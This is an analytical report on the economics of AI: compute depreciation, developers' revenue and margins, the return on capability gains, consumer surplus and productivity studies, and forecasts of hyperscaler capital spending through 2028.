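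The assumed life of the servers changes reported profits even though it doesn't change cash flow. Accountants spread the price of an asset over its life as depreciation. For $100 billion of servers, that is $20 billion a year over five years or $33 billion over three, so assuming the longer life adds $13 billion to profits in each of the first three years. If the company assumes five years but the servers are worthless after three, it has to write off the remaining $40 billion at once. Depreciation also leaves out the return that investors require, so a company can report a profit and still fail the payback test.

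Part of the disagreement comes from mixing up physical and economic life. A chip may run for many years, but it is worth running only while it earns more than its electricity and upkeep, and in a data center short of power, a newer chip in the same place might earn more. Performance per dollar of new chips rose about 45 percent a year between 2023 and 2025. If rents fell to match, an old chip would earn only 69 percent of its first-year rent in its second year and 23 percent in its fifth. The first-year rent R on $100 billion of chips would then have to satisfy

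100 = Σ R × 0.69^(t−1) ÷ 1.1^t

where t runs over the years of the chip's life. R comes to about $45 billion for a five-year life and $54 billion for a three-year life, compared with $26 billion and $40 billion when rents stay level. When rents fall this fast, the last two years bring in little money, and the date on which the owner retires the chip matters less than the price of new ones.

Rents have not behaved this way so far. Epoch AI found that the price of a chip-hour rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, so owners of older chips could earn more from them than the year before. This is evidence against very short useful lives while compute is scarce, but it is much weaker evidence about 2028, when the chips now on order will be competing for the same customers. Rents for chips that are already three or four years old would be the most useful data for settling the dispute, because the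 useful lives in company accounts are only assumptions.

### Revenue against the cost of compute

Revenue should cover the compute for serving users right away, but research compute pays off only later, if the resulting models sell. Epoch AI separates the two for three companies:

| Company and period | Revenue ($m) | Compute for serving users ($m) | Research compute ($m) | Revenue per dollar of serving compute | Revenue per dollar of all compute |
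|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,500 | 2,700 | 4,100 | 1.67 | 0.66 |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | 53 | 38 | 142 | 1.39 | 0.29 |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | 27 | 9 | 183 | 3.00 | 0.14 |

All three companies earned more from users than they spent on compute to serve them, but not enough to pay for research compute as well. The table doesn't support the conclusion that these companies sell their product below cost, though their total losses alone might suggest it.

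Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute has since risen from 66 cents to about $1.75. In the first nine months of 2026, its revenue was $33.2 billion and its compute and infrastructure cost about $19 billion. The table below uses figures from Rijo and Nolan, with the first quarter calculated by subtraction.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue ($bn) | Growth from previous quarter | Operating result ($bn) | Adjusted operating margin |
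|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | no figure | −1.7 | no figure |
| Second | 11.6 | 144% | +1.0 | 19% |
| Third | 17.0 | 47% | −0.6 | 15% |

The adjusted margin leaves out the donation charges and the shares that Anthropic gives its staff. Paying staff in shares uses no cash, but it reduces the value of each existing share, so investors should look at the margin both with and without these costs. Net losses are of little use here because they include the accounting charge on Anthropic's convertible notes. Rijo gives a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, although the company lost only $0.7 billion from operations.

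OpenAI's losses are much larger. Cape Fear Advisors, citing audited accounts that reached the press, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. OpenAI spent an estimated $16.3 billion on compute that year, so it earned about 80 cents of revenue per dollar of compute, more than Anthropic did. But it planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and its annualized revenue reached $50 billion only at the end of September. If it keeps to that plan, its revenue for the year will almost certainly be lower than its compute spending.

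Gross margins need the same care as revenue. PitchBook (2026) used data on compute to estimate Anthropic's gross margin at about 44 percent for the second quarter of 2026. The 40 percent margin for 2025 subtracts only the cost of serving users. The 44 percent probably subtracts research compute too, because all of Anthropic's compute together took about 55 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026, which leaves almost the same margin. If so, the true improvement is much larger than four points.

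The payback formula also applies to research. A trained model loses its value quickly, because open-weight models have been only about four months behind the best closed ones. If a model earns a premium for one year, it must bring in 1.10 times its cost to return 10 percent, so Anthropic's $4.1 billion of research compute in 2025 had to bring in about $4.5 billion. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue exceeded the cost of all its compute by about $14 billion. That money also has to pay for staff, and models trained in 2026 earned some of it, but the 2025 research seems to have paid for itself.

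### Why OpenAI's revenue was both $70 billion and $50 billion

In late September 2026 the press reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion, a figure that the Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) attributes to the company itself. Documents for its investors then put annualized revenue at close to $50 billion at the end of that month, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*.

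The two figures count sales through cloud companies differently. As You and Bye explain, when a customer buys access to a model through a cloud platform, OpenAI normally records only its own share of the sale, while Anthropic records the full price. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) cites sources who said that the $70 billion figure counted partner sales in full, as Anthropic does.

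Suppose a customer pays a cloud provider $100 to use a model and the provider passes $20 on to the developer. Under OpenAI's usual method, the developer records $20 of revenue, while under Anthropic's it records $100 of revenue and $80 of costs. The profit is $20 either way, but the margin is 100 percent under OpenAI's method and 20 percent under Anthropic's. If all of OpenAI's partner sales were split this way, $25 billion of them would explain the whole gap.

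The choice of method can change which company appears to be ahead. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue annualizes to $68 billion, so OpenAI looks a quarter smaller at $50 billion and about the same size at $70 billion. The $70 billion figure is better for comparing the companies, and the $50 billion figure is better for tracking OpenAI over time. There was also earlier reason to doubt the $70 billion figure. An estimate by You and Bye had put OpenAI at just over $40 billion in August, and a rise of around 70 percent in about a month would have been extraordinary even for this industry.

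### How revenue responds to capability

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes an elasticity of an AI company's budget with respect to capability. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so the elasticity is

ε = change in ln(budget) ÷ change in ECI

An ε of 0.10 means one more ECI point raises the budget by about 10 percent. Cunningham and colleagues do not estimate ε, but they ask companies for data on how their financing costs change as their models improve. A company's budget can grow through sales or fundraising, and the researchers note that outside investment pays for most of what AI companies spend. For investors, the budget is a poor measure of success because optimism alone can raise it, and revenue is a better one.

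A rough version with revenue is easy to calculate. By You and Bye's figures, the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 4.7-fold in 2025. The best ECI score has been rising by 14 points a year, so

ε ≈ ln 4.7 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.11

or about 12 percent more revenue per point. This ratio overstates the effect of capability because some customers were only just discovering models that already existed. You and Bye call this diffusion and expect that revenue would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving. Suppose revenue would have doubled in 2025 without any better models. Capability then accounts for growth of 4.7 ÷ 2, or 2.35-fold, and ε falls to about 0.06. Nobody knows the true contribution of diffusion, and the estimate depends on it heavily.

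Revenue also responds unevenly to capability gains. OpenAI earned $28 million in 2022, when its technology was a niche product, and reached an annualized $1 billion in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4. You and Bye suggest that coding agents crossed a similar threshold in late 2025, around the release of Claude Opus 4.5. If the ECI rose by 3.5 points each quarter in 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew by about 29 percent per point in the second quarter and 12 percent per point in the third. An average over a few years may therefore depend mostly on how many such thresholds those years included.

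Gui and Dai (2026), in *Power Couple?*, go further and put numbers on a full relationship between capability and value. Their subject is whether AI growth encourages investment in renewable energy, and their model needs to know whether the value of capability rises faster than the energy it takes. Buyers' willingness to pay is

V = θ × x^λ

where x is capability on a scale from 0 to 1, θ is the value of the most capable model possible at the time, and λ is the elasticity. The energy needed rises as x^2.47.

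| Scenario based on | λ | Rise in value from 10% more capability | Rise in energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.46 | 39% | 27% |
| China | 3.19 | 36% | 27% |
| European Union | 1.98 | 21% | 27% |

In the first two scenarios, value grows faster than energy costs, so a developer keeps working toward the most capable model it can build. In the European scenario, energy costs eventually limit how capable a model it builds.

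An investor can't use these elasticities to estimate what capability earns, because Gui and Dai fitted them to AI investment instead of revenue. During a bubble, investment would rise faster than capability, so λ would rise while returns worsened. In the American scenario, θ is $109 billion, close to private AI investment in the United States in 2024, and electricity for the most capable model costs at most $29 billion. The calculation counts investors' money as income and leaves out the cost of chips and staff, so the model's developer makes at least $80 billion, in a period when the leading real developers were losing money.

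Each λ is also estimated from only three yearly observations, and Gui and Dai report that other estimation methods can move China and the European Union across the 2.47 threshold. They measure capability with MMMU, a test of questions that combine text and images. Its scores can't exceed 100 percent, so they rise more slowly near the top, and the same growth in investment then produces a higher λ. Gui and Dai describe the case study as an illustration, and their general argument doesn't depend on which region has which value.

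### What price differences can reveal

Comparing stronger and weaker models on sale at the same time avoids some of these problems, because all of them face the same wave of new customers. An analyst can fit

ln(price) = constant + b × ECI + other features

where the other features include speed and the length of text a model can handle. If a model 8 points ahead of another sold for twice as much, b would be ln 2 ÷ 8, or about 0.09, so each point would be worth a price increase of about 9 percent.

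Cost per finished task is a fairer basis for comparing models than list price per token (a small piece of text that models process), since one model may use many more tokens than another on the same job. Suppose a strong model costs $1 per task and fails 10 percent of the time, while a weak one costs 20 cents and fails 40 percent of the time. Each failure costs $10 of an employee's time. The expected cost is $1 + 0.1 × $10 = $2.00 with the strong model and $0.20 + 0.4 × $10 = $4.20 with the weak one. The buyer would pay up to $3.20 for the strong model but pays only $1, and so keeps $2.20. The price gap of 80 cents thus greatly understates what the extra capability is worth to the buyer, though it is a fair guide to what the seller can collect while rivals offer similar models. The gap can also overstate the seller's return, because a stronger model often costs more to run.

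Returns depend on sales volumes as well as prices. China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10 percent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI, although Chinese models have trailed American ones by only seven months on average. This is consistent with customers paying mostly for the best model available. But Chinese firms also give many models away and have a different home market, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the revenue gap is due to capability.

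Anthropic's accounts provide cleaner evidence, though only for one seller. Nolan reports that contract discounts and lower prices on new model versions reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Without them, third-quarter revenue would have been about 3.5 percent higher. Customers got better models for slightly less money, so part of the gain from capability went to them. At this rate, prices would fall by about 13 percent a year, which is slow compared with Anthropic's sales growth.

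### The average dollar and the next dollar

The methods so far mostly measure the average return on everything a company has spent. Someone deciding whether to invest more needs the return on the next dollar, which can be much lower. If income V depends on spending S as V = c × S^e, the two are linked by

return on the next dollar = e × V ÷ S

so the next dollar earns less than the average one whenever the elasticity e is below 1.

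Suppose half of Anthropic's annualized compute bill of $40 billion is for research and half is for serving users (the real split for 2026 isn't public). With $68 billion of annualized revenue, $48 billion remains after serving costs, or $2.40 for each dollar of research compute. To find e, multiply the revenue response per ECI point by the 6.5 points that each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute seems to add. This gives 0.11 × 6.5 = 0.72 if capability caused all of the revenue growth in 2025, and 0.06 × 6.5 = 0.40 if revenue would have doubled anyway. The next dollar of research compute then brings in $1.73 in the first case and 96 cents in the second. In the second case, the company would lose money by expanding research compute, even though its average return is $2.40 per dollar.

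Cunningham and colleagues use the same product to ask whether AI progress could pay for its own acceleration. In their model, the loop from capability to income to training compute would be self-sustaining if e exceeded 1. Both values here are below 1. Using the growth rate for early 2026, when the two companies' combined revenue was rising at a rate of 7.5-fold a year, would give 0.94 before any allowance for diffusion.

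In Gui and Dai's American scenario, by contrast, value grows faster than energy use, so the next dollar spent on electricity returns about 1.4 times as much as the average dollar. The difference comes from fitting value to investment, which is a reason to prefer the lower estimates.

Anthropic's recent results also show a lower return at the margin. Adjusted operating profit rose from about $2.2 billion in the second quarter to $2.5 billion in the third, while revenue rose by $5.4 billion. The extra revenue earned a margin of about 6 percent, compared with 15 percent on total revenue. Because the published margins are rounded, the true figure could be between 4 and 9 percent. Expensive short-term compute explains much of the difference. Anthropic expects to replace it with cheaper capacity of its own, so the margin on new revenue may recover.

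A company can also earn a higher return on its next dollar than the industry does. If a developer spends $10 billion on a better model and gains $15 billion in sales, $12 billion of which it takes from a rival, its own investors do well. For someone who owns shares in both companies, the $10 billion produced only $3 billion of new sales. This is the mechanism behind the Bank for International Settlements' warning about an investment race.

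### Is the buildout a bubble?

People who think so can point to Anthropic's binding commitments through 2030, which come to about $105 billion a year, or 1.5 times its current annualized revenue. Its customers have made no commitments on that scale. Most of its revenue comes from token use, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), and customers who pay by usage can quickly cut their spending in a recession or switch to a cheaper model.

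Growth has already slowed, too. You and Bye calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then took about four months to double again, though they warn that the dates and amounts are uncertain. Few companies have kept up such growth for long. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* found only four American companies in fifty years that had grown from less than $1 billion in revenue to more than $10 billion within three years. Of those four, only Google later reached $100 billion. This history is less discouraging than it was in 2025, because OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue passed $100 billion in August 2026, though neither company has reached that level alone.

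Investors have priced shares on the expectation that much of this growth will continue. PitchBook estimates that to justify its $965 billion valuation, Anthropic would need gross margins of 40 to 50 percent and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Revenue would have to grow from today's $68 billion by about 50 to 60 percent a year for four years. That is far slower than its recent growth, but if the company fell short, people who bought shares at that valuation could lose money even if it became one of the largest companies in the world.

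The main argument that demand justifies the buildout is that compute is in short supply. In April 2026, when analysts expected nearly $700 billion of hyperscaler capex for the year, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the industry still wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. Compute was getting cheaper, but use was growing faster than prices were falling. Rising chip rents and the premium that Anthropic pays for short-term capacity are better evidence of demand than anyone's statements about it, because buyers actually pay them and both would fall in a glut.

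A shortage can also arise when companies sell their product too cheaply and investors cover the loss. That may partly explain the shortage at OpenAI, given its 2025 losses, but it fits Anthropic less well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that Anthropic had raised about $141 billion and still had about $131 billion on hand, so it has used little of its investors' money, though this is partly because suppliers have let it pay later.

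Anthropic's customers also increase their spending over time. Rijo reports a net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning customers from a year ago now spend about nine times as much. If that rate applied to all $1.4 billion of revenue from the third quarter of 2025, those customers would account for $12.4 billion of the $17.0 billion a year later. The growth doesn't come only from small experiments, since companies just trying out a new tool would be unlikely to increase their spending ninefold, and about 250 customers have each spent more than $10 million over twelve months. The retention rate will fall, though, because it covers a year of very fast growth.

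High rental prices and growing sales show that compute already in use earns good money, while fears of a bubble are mostly about capacity that will open in 2027 and later. Both sides could be right if today's chips pay off but those now on order arrive after growth has slowed. In that case, chipmakers would lose least on the chips already ordered because they are paid on delivery, while cloud companies and AI developers would be left with the equipment and the contracts.

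If industry revenue tripled each year from its June 2026 level of $175 billion, it would reach $525 billion by mid-2027, well above the $300 billion to $400 billion that the payback test requires for the capex of 2025 and 2026. If it grew 50 percent a year, it would reach $300 billion in late 2027 and $400 billion in mid-2028. By then the industry would need more revenue, because each further year of AI capex at the 2026 level adds $200 billion to $260 billion to the requirement.

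## Estimating what capability gains return to users and the public

American users would want about $183 billion a year to give up generative AI, according to a July 2026 survey. That is slightly more than the industry's annualized worldwide revenue in June. AI companies don't collect this value, so estimates of investors' returns leave it out. But the estimate is much rougher than the revenue figure. Changing the survey method's limit on the highest answers could make the total less than a third as large, or 60 percent larger.

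An analyst can divide the yearly value of AI into three parts:

total value = sellers' profit + users' surplus + effects on everyone else

A price cut, such as Anthropic's recent discounts, moves value from AI companies to their users without changing the total. Surveys can estimate the surplus of individual users, while the gains of business users show up mostly as higher productivity. The effects on everyone else include faster research, pollution and lost skills, and nobody has a good estimate of their total value.

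### What people would accept to give up AI

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all generative AI tools for one month in exchange for money. Each person saw one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The study had 1,491 usable answers in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. People who give up AI also save any subscription fee, so the smallest payment they would accept measures their surplus after that fee.

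The researchers fitted a curve to the answers. In rearranged form, it is

share who keep AI when offered p dollars = 1 ÷ (1 + (p ÷ m)^β)

where m is the median value and β sets how quickly the share falls as the offer rises. The mean value per user is the area under this curve from zero to $500. In March 2026 it was $124.50 a month, which gives

115.33 million users × $124.50 × 12 months = $172.3 billion a year

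The same calculation for July 2025 uses 98.78 million users and $98 a month, and gives $116.2 billion. Stanford HAI reports $112 billion for 2025 because it counts 95 million users. Both of the study's user counts cover only adults under 65.

The median in March 2026 was $11.48, less than a tenth of the mean, so half of users would have given up every AI tool for a month for that amount or less. If everyone valued AI at the median, the total would be $16 billion a year. The median better describes a typical user, but the mean is still the right figure for a total because people who depend on AI every day lose more than those who rarely use it.

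Because a minority of users accounts for most of the total, the $500 limit matters a great deal. A β of about 0.41 reproduces the published mean and median, and the same curve then shows what other limits would give:

| Highest monthly value counted | Mean per user | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $39 | $53 billion |
| $500 (used in the study) | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | about $200 | about $280 billion |

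With β below 1, the area under the curve never stops growing, so the mean would be infinite if no limit were set. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think their total may be too low, because 12 percent of respondents offered $500 still refused. But the fitted curve implies that 17 or 18 percent would refuse, so it may also exaggerate how many people place a very high value on AI. If each of the seven offers went to the same number of people, the 12 percent is about 33 respondents.

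The offers were hypothetical, and people may answer differently when they have to give something up. People also tend to ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, so AI companies couldn't collect $172 billion by raising prices.

### Did better models make AI more valuable to users?

The survey measures the value of having AI at all, not the value of a better model. Changes between surveys are more useful for studying capability. From July 2025 to March 2026, the mean value rose 27 percent and the number of users rose 17 percent. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* describes a later survey, which produced the $183 billion total for July 2026. Value per user had fallen slightly since March, so all of the growth in total value since then came from new users.

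Value per user therefore rose by less than 27 percent over the full year, while the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 14 points. That is less than 2 percent per point, compared with about 12 percent per point for the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. One likely reason is that three quarters of the people surveyed in March had no paid subscription, and free versions often don't include the best models. New users may also value AI less than early ones did, which would lower the average even if each user's valuation had gone up.

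### How surplus compares with revenue

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their total surplus with worldwide consumer revenue of $14.2 billion in 2025, which would make the surplus 12 times as large as revenue. For 2024, Collis estimated a surplus of $97 billion and American revenue of about $7 billion, and concluded that consumers received about 93 percent of the gains.

Each comparison leaves out either most of what businesses pay or the recent growth in sales. The industry's annualized revenue, including sales to businesses, reached $175 billion in June 2026, which lowers the ratio of surplus to revenue from 12 to about 1. But this ratio compares the surplus of individual Americans with worldwide revenue from all customers. A fair ratio would also count the surplus of businesses and of people in other countries, and no survey provides either.

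### Giving workers models of different sizes

Experiments can better isolate the effect of capability by randomly assigning different models to similar workers. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) recruited 300 professional translators, who completed 1,800 short tasks from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translator worked either without AI or with one of 13 language models that differed in training compute. Professional graders scored the translations, and translators earned a bonus for good scores.

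In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (the two papers share a main title), Merali (2025) repeated the design with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Their tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included revising a report, interpreting a statistical test and making a project schedule.

| Effect of ten times more training compute | Translators, 2024 | Consultants, analysts and managers, 2025 |
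|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 12.3% less | 6% less, not statistically significant |
| Quality of the worker's result, on a seven-point scale | 0.25 points higher | No change |
| Earnings per minute, with bonuses | 16.1% higher | About 10% higher, not statistically significant |
| Quality of the model's answer without a worker | Not tested | 0.51 points higher |

The translation result depends somewhat on the method. The 12.3 percent figure is the average number of seconds saved divided by the average time per task, while the paper's own regression on the logarithm of time gives about 9 percent. Slower translators saved 21 percent of their time, and faster ones saved 5 percent. In the second experiment, the 95 percent interval for time runs from a saving of 16 percent to a loss of 6 percent, which is consistent with extra compute making no difference.

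Merali also finds that time per task falls by about 8 percent for each year of model progress, a statistically significant result. But the regression includes the group without AI and treats it as if it had a model from November 2022, so part of the 8 percent could come from having any model instead of none.

On analytical tasks, the best models working alone scored above 6 out of 7 for quality, while people without AI averaged 3.5. People with a model to help them averaged about 4.3, no matter how good the model was. They improved weak models' drafts and made strong models' drafts worse. Many could have earned the bonus, which required a 5, by handing in a strong model's answer unchanged, and the experiment doesn't show why they didn't.

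As measured by the ECI, ten times more training compute is worth roughly a year of recent progress. Time horizons on software tasks have grown about tenfold in a typical recent year, but a comparable gain in capability saved these workers only 6 to 12 percent of their time. An analyst who assumed that workers' output rises in proportion to time horizons would greatly overestimate the gain in output.

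The tested models are now old. The largest in the translation study was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the second study went up to GPT-5, which scored more than 12 ECI points below the best model of June 2026. *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, Merali's summary of the work, adds that participants used a plain chat window, in which the models couldn't run code or use other tools. Today's agents can do many tasks from start to finish, and for those tasks the rising scores of models working alone may be a better guide than the flat scores of people using them. Merali plans to have a standing panel of professionals repeat a set of tasks whenever a major model comes out, which would help keep the results current.

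### From tasks to the whole economy

Merali uses the second experiment to project a productivity gain of about 20 percent for the United States over ten years. The method comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who had estimated a gain of about 0.5 percent from AI:

total gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × labor's share of costs × average gain per task

With Merali's numbers, this is 0.199 × 0.57 × 1.751, or 19.9 percent. The factor of 1.751 combines an 81 percent increase in base earnings per minute among workers with AI and five years of 8 percent time savings.

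The 81 percent is probably too high. It comes from dividing a gain of $0.56 a minute by $0.69, which is the constant in a regression that adjusts for profession and task. The group without AI averaged $0.98. Without the adjustment, the gain is $0.49, or 50 percent, and the ten-year projection falls to about 14.5 percent. Average time per task fell by only 6 percent. Average earnings per minute can rise much more than that because a few very fast workers can raise the average a great deal. Using the 6 percent figure lowers the projection to 7 percent but leaves out improvements in quality. All three projections assume that the time savings continue and that firms use AI for every exposed task.

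The economy-wide evidence from 2026 shows much smaller gains so far. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 finance executives in the United States near the end of 2025. They asked how AI had changed each firm's revenue and employment, and subtracted one from the other:

growth in revenue per worker = growth in revenue − growth in employment

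On average, AI had raised revenue per worker by 0.6 percent in 2025, and the executives expected a further 1.8 percent in 2026. A 0.6 percent gain across the whole economy of roughly $30 trillion would be worth about $180 billion a year. The gain may not apply that widely, because it was closely linked to developing products and reaching customers, and some of the added revenue probably came from competitors. Adding the $180 billion to the consumer surplus might also count some benefits twice, since almost half of the people in the March survey used AI at work.

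When Baslandze and colleagues asked directly about output per worker, executives reported larger gains than their revenue and employment figures implied. This may be because better service or faster work takes time to bring in revenue, or because the executives were too optimistic.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a larger and less encouraging survey, covered nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. More than 80 percent reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years, though the share is nine in ten in another version of the abstract. The executives expected a productivity gain of 1.4 percent over the next three years, less than the American finance executives expected for 2026 alone. Those who used AI averaged only 1.5 hours of use a week.

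Small totals like these are consistent with large gains on particular tasks. Stanford HAI lists gains of 14 to 15 percent in customer support, 26 percent in software development and 50 percent in marketing output. But AI supports only 1 to 7 percent of American work hours, according to research that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite. If AI made those hours 25 percent more productive, the economy as a whole would gain 0.25 to 1.75 percent, which is similar to what the executives report.

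Official statistics are too imprecise to detect an effect of that size reliably. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* covers the year to the third quarter of 2026, and the bureau's next release, *Productivity and Costs* (2026), revised the figure to 2.4 percent. That revision was half as large as the AI effect that American executives reported for 2025. Productivity has grown by 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, faster than the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle but close to the 2.2 percent average since 1947. Part of that faster growth came before ChatGPT was released.

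Economists disagree about whether AI has already raised measured productivity. Imas changed position in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* in March 2026, after a large upward revision to the figures, and now sees signs of a gain. Brynjolfsson agrees. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* objects that the data are noisy and that spending on AI infrastructure could explain the growth in output. It also notes that Brynjolfsson co-founded an AI consulting firm. A longer record would help settle the question, as would evidence that productivity grew fastest in the industries that use AI most.

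### How much innovators keep

A common argument for a large public benefit is that innovators usually keep very little of the value they create. It rests on the economist William Nordhaus's 2004 study *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite its estimate as around 3 percent, but the figure Nordhaus gives is 2.2 percent. He used data on American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001, and estimated that innovators at first capture about 7 percent of the gains and that this profit shrinks by about 20 percent a year as others catch up. For a benefit that lasts indefinitely, a simplified version of the calculation is

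innovator's share = a × r ÷ (r + d)

where a is the initial share, d is the yearly decline and r is the discount rate. With a discount rate of 9 percent, this gives 0.07 × 0.09 ÷ 0.29, or 2.2 percent.

The estimate shows that most of an innovation's value normally goes to people other than its inventors. Imitation by open-weight developers could shrink AI profits in the same way.

The 2.2 percent figure can't show how much AI is worth, because it is an average over many industries and decades. Dividing Anthropic's operating profit of $1.0 billion in the second quarter of 2026 by 0.022 would imply a social value of $45 billion. The same calculation for the next quarter, when Anthropic had an operating loss, would imply that the company was harming society, even though it had more customers and better models. The 2.2 percent also refers to profit, while the 7 percent for producers in Collis's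 estimate refers to revenue, so the two aren't comparable. Much of the profit from AI has so far gone to chipmakers, and a study of AI developers alone would miss it.

### What public research returns

Estimates of the return on government research are meant to count the gains to the whole economy. Governments may spend more on research when the economy is doing well, so a simple correlation between research budgets and growth could be misleading. For *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023), the economists Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens therefore went through the major changes in research funding at five federal agencies since the Second World War and looked for those that had little to do with the state of the economy. They then tracked productivity in the following years.

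Increases in nondefense research raised business productivity in the long run, while defense research had no similarly clear effect. To turn such a result into a return, an economist calculates

return = elasticity of output × output ÷ stock of public research

Suppose that 1 percent more public research raises output by 0.1 percent, and that yearly output is 17 times the stock of research. One more dollar of research then adds $1.70 of output a year, a return of 170 percent. Fieldhouse and Mertens first estimated returns of 150 to 300 percent, then revised the range to 140 to 210 percent in a later version of the study.

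These returns aren't directly comparable to the much lower 10 percent that an investor might require from a data center. The return on public research counts gains to everyone, whereas the investor's return counts only what the owners receive. A fair comparison would add users' surplus and the benefits to other companies to the private return, and adjust for how long the gains take to arrive. If public research takes ten years to pay off, $1.40 of extra output is worth about 71 cents today at a discount rate of 7 percent.

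The estimates also combine health, energy, space and basic science, so the return on AI research could be higher or lower. They are based on fairly modest changes in past budgets. A program many times larger might run short of good projects or researchers, which would lower its return.

Public money also often pays for work that companies neglect, such as training researchers or running safety tests that no customer pays for. But when a government buys AI chips, it gets the same short-lived equipment as a company does. The high past returns on research are therefore weak evidence that public data centers are worth building, unless researchers use them for work that companies wouldn't fund.

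## Projecting spending and capability forward

If the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft keeps growing at its recent rate, it will reach about $1.25 trillion in 2027. Analysts also expect it to exceed $1 trillion that year, but several expect growth to drop sharply in 2028. If growth does drop, and if capability depends on compute as closely as one published model implies, the time horizon of the best AI models would double about every eight months instead of every 3.6 months.

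### Extending the capex trend

The simplest projection multiplies the latest yearly total by a constant growth factor:

capex after t years = $730 billion × 1.72^t

The $730 billion is the midpoint of the four companies' October guidance for 2026, and 1.72 is Epoch AI's growth factor for 2023–2025. The formula gives $1.26 trillion for 2027, $2.2 trillion for 2028 and $6.4 trillion for 2030. The 2030 figure is about a fifth of today's US GDP, so growth will almost certainly slow before then, but the formula is a reasonable guide for one year, perhaps two.

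The companies have given no totals for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026 and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion together. The research firm TrendForce forecasts more than $1.5 trillion for nine American and Chinese companies (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*). In August, the bank Morgan Stanley forecast $1.2 trillion in global cloud computing capital spending for 2027 (金融界, *摩根士丹利预计2027年全球云计算资本支出达1.2万亿美元*, 2026). In October, it published a broader forecast of $1.5 trillion (张, *AI资本开支暗藏“租赁账单”！摩根士丹利将2027年投资额上调至1.5万亿美元*).

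| Projection | What it covers | 2026 ($bn) | 2027 ($bn) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | Four companies | 730 | 1,260 | 72% |
| Fitzgerald | Four companies | 730 | about 1,000 | 37% |
| Morgan Stanley, August | Cloud companies worldwide | about 920 | 1,200 | 30% |
| TrendForce, October | Nine companies | 957 | over 1,500 | 60% |
| Morgan Stanley, October | Large and smaller cloud companies, with leases | 980 | 1,580 | about 60% |

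The projections cover different companies, so their growth rates are easier to compare than their totals. Morgan Stanley's projection rose between August and October partly because it used a wider definition of spending. Without $195 billion of leases, its October figure for 2027 would be about $1.39 trillion.

Morgan Stanley expects growth of only 14 percent in 2028. Goldman Sachs also expects growth to slow that year, with AI investment rising from 1.8 percent of US GDP in 2026 to 2.5 percent in 2027 and 2.8 percent in 2028.

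### How wrong past forecasts were

Analysts have predicted a slowdown before. In September 2025 they assumed a sharp one (Fortune, 2025), and in January 2026 some warned of one again (Edwards, *The $600 billion wave of AI ‘capex’ growth boosting stocks*, 2026). The table compares earlier forecasts with what followed. Its first and third rows come from Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025), and the second adds up company forecasts reported by Morningstar.

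| Date of forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 and of 2025 | Growth of about 20% in each year | Over 50% in both years |
| August 2025 | Four companies add $50 billion in 2026 | About $314 billion, by October guidance |
| December 2025 | Quarterly growth slows to 25% by the end of 2026 | 84% in the third quarter of 2026 |

The average forecast for hyperscaler capex in 2026 rose 71 percent in ten months, from $465 billion in October 2025 to $527 billion that December and $794 billion in August 2026. Analysts' forecasts were too low even at short range. Just before Alphabet raised its 2026 guidance to between $195 billion and $205 billion in July, analysts expected it to spend $187.8 billion, according to S&P Global (2026).

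In 2024 and 2025, capex ended up at least 25 percent above the level that early forecasts implied (1.5 ÷ 1.2), because the slowdown they expected didn't come. Adding the same margin to a forecast of 60 percent growth would mean that capex doubles in 2027, but this correction would make the error worse in the year that the slowdown does come. A range from Fitzgerald's 37 percent to the trend's 72 percent is more sensible for 2027.

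### When capex outgrows cash flow

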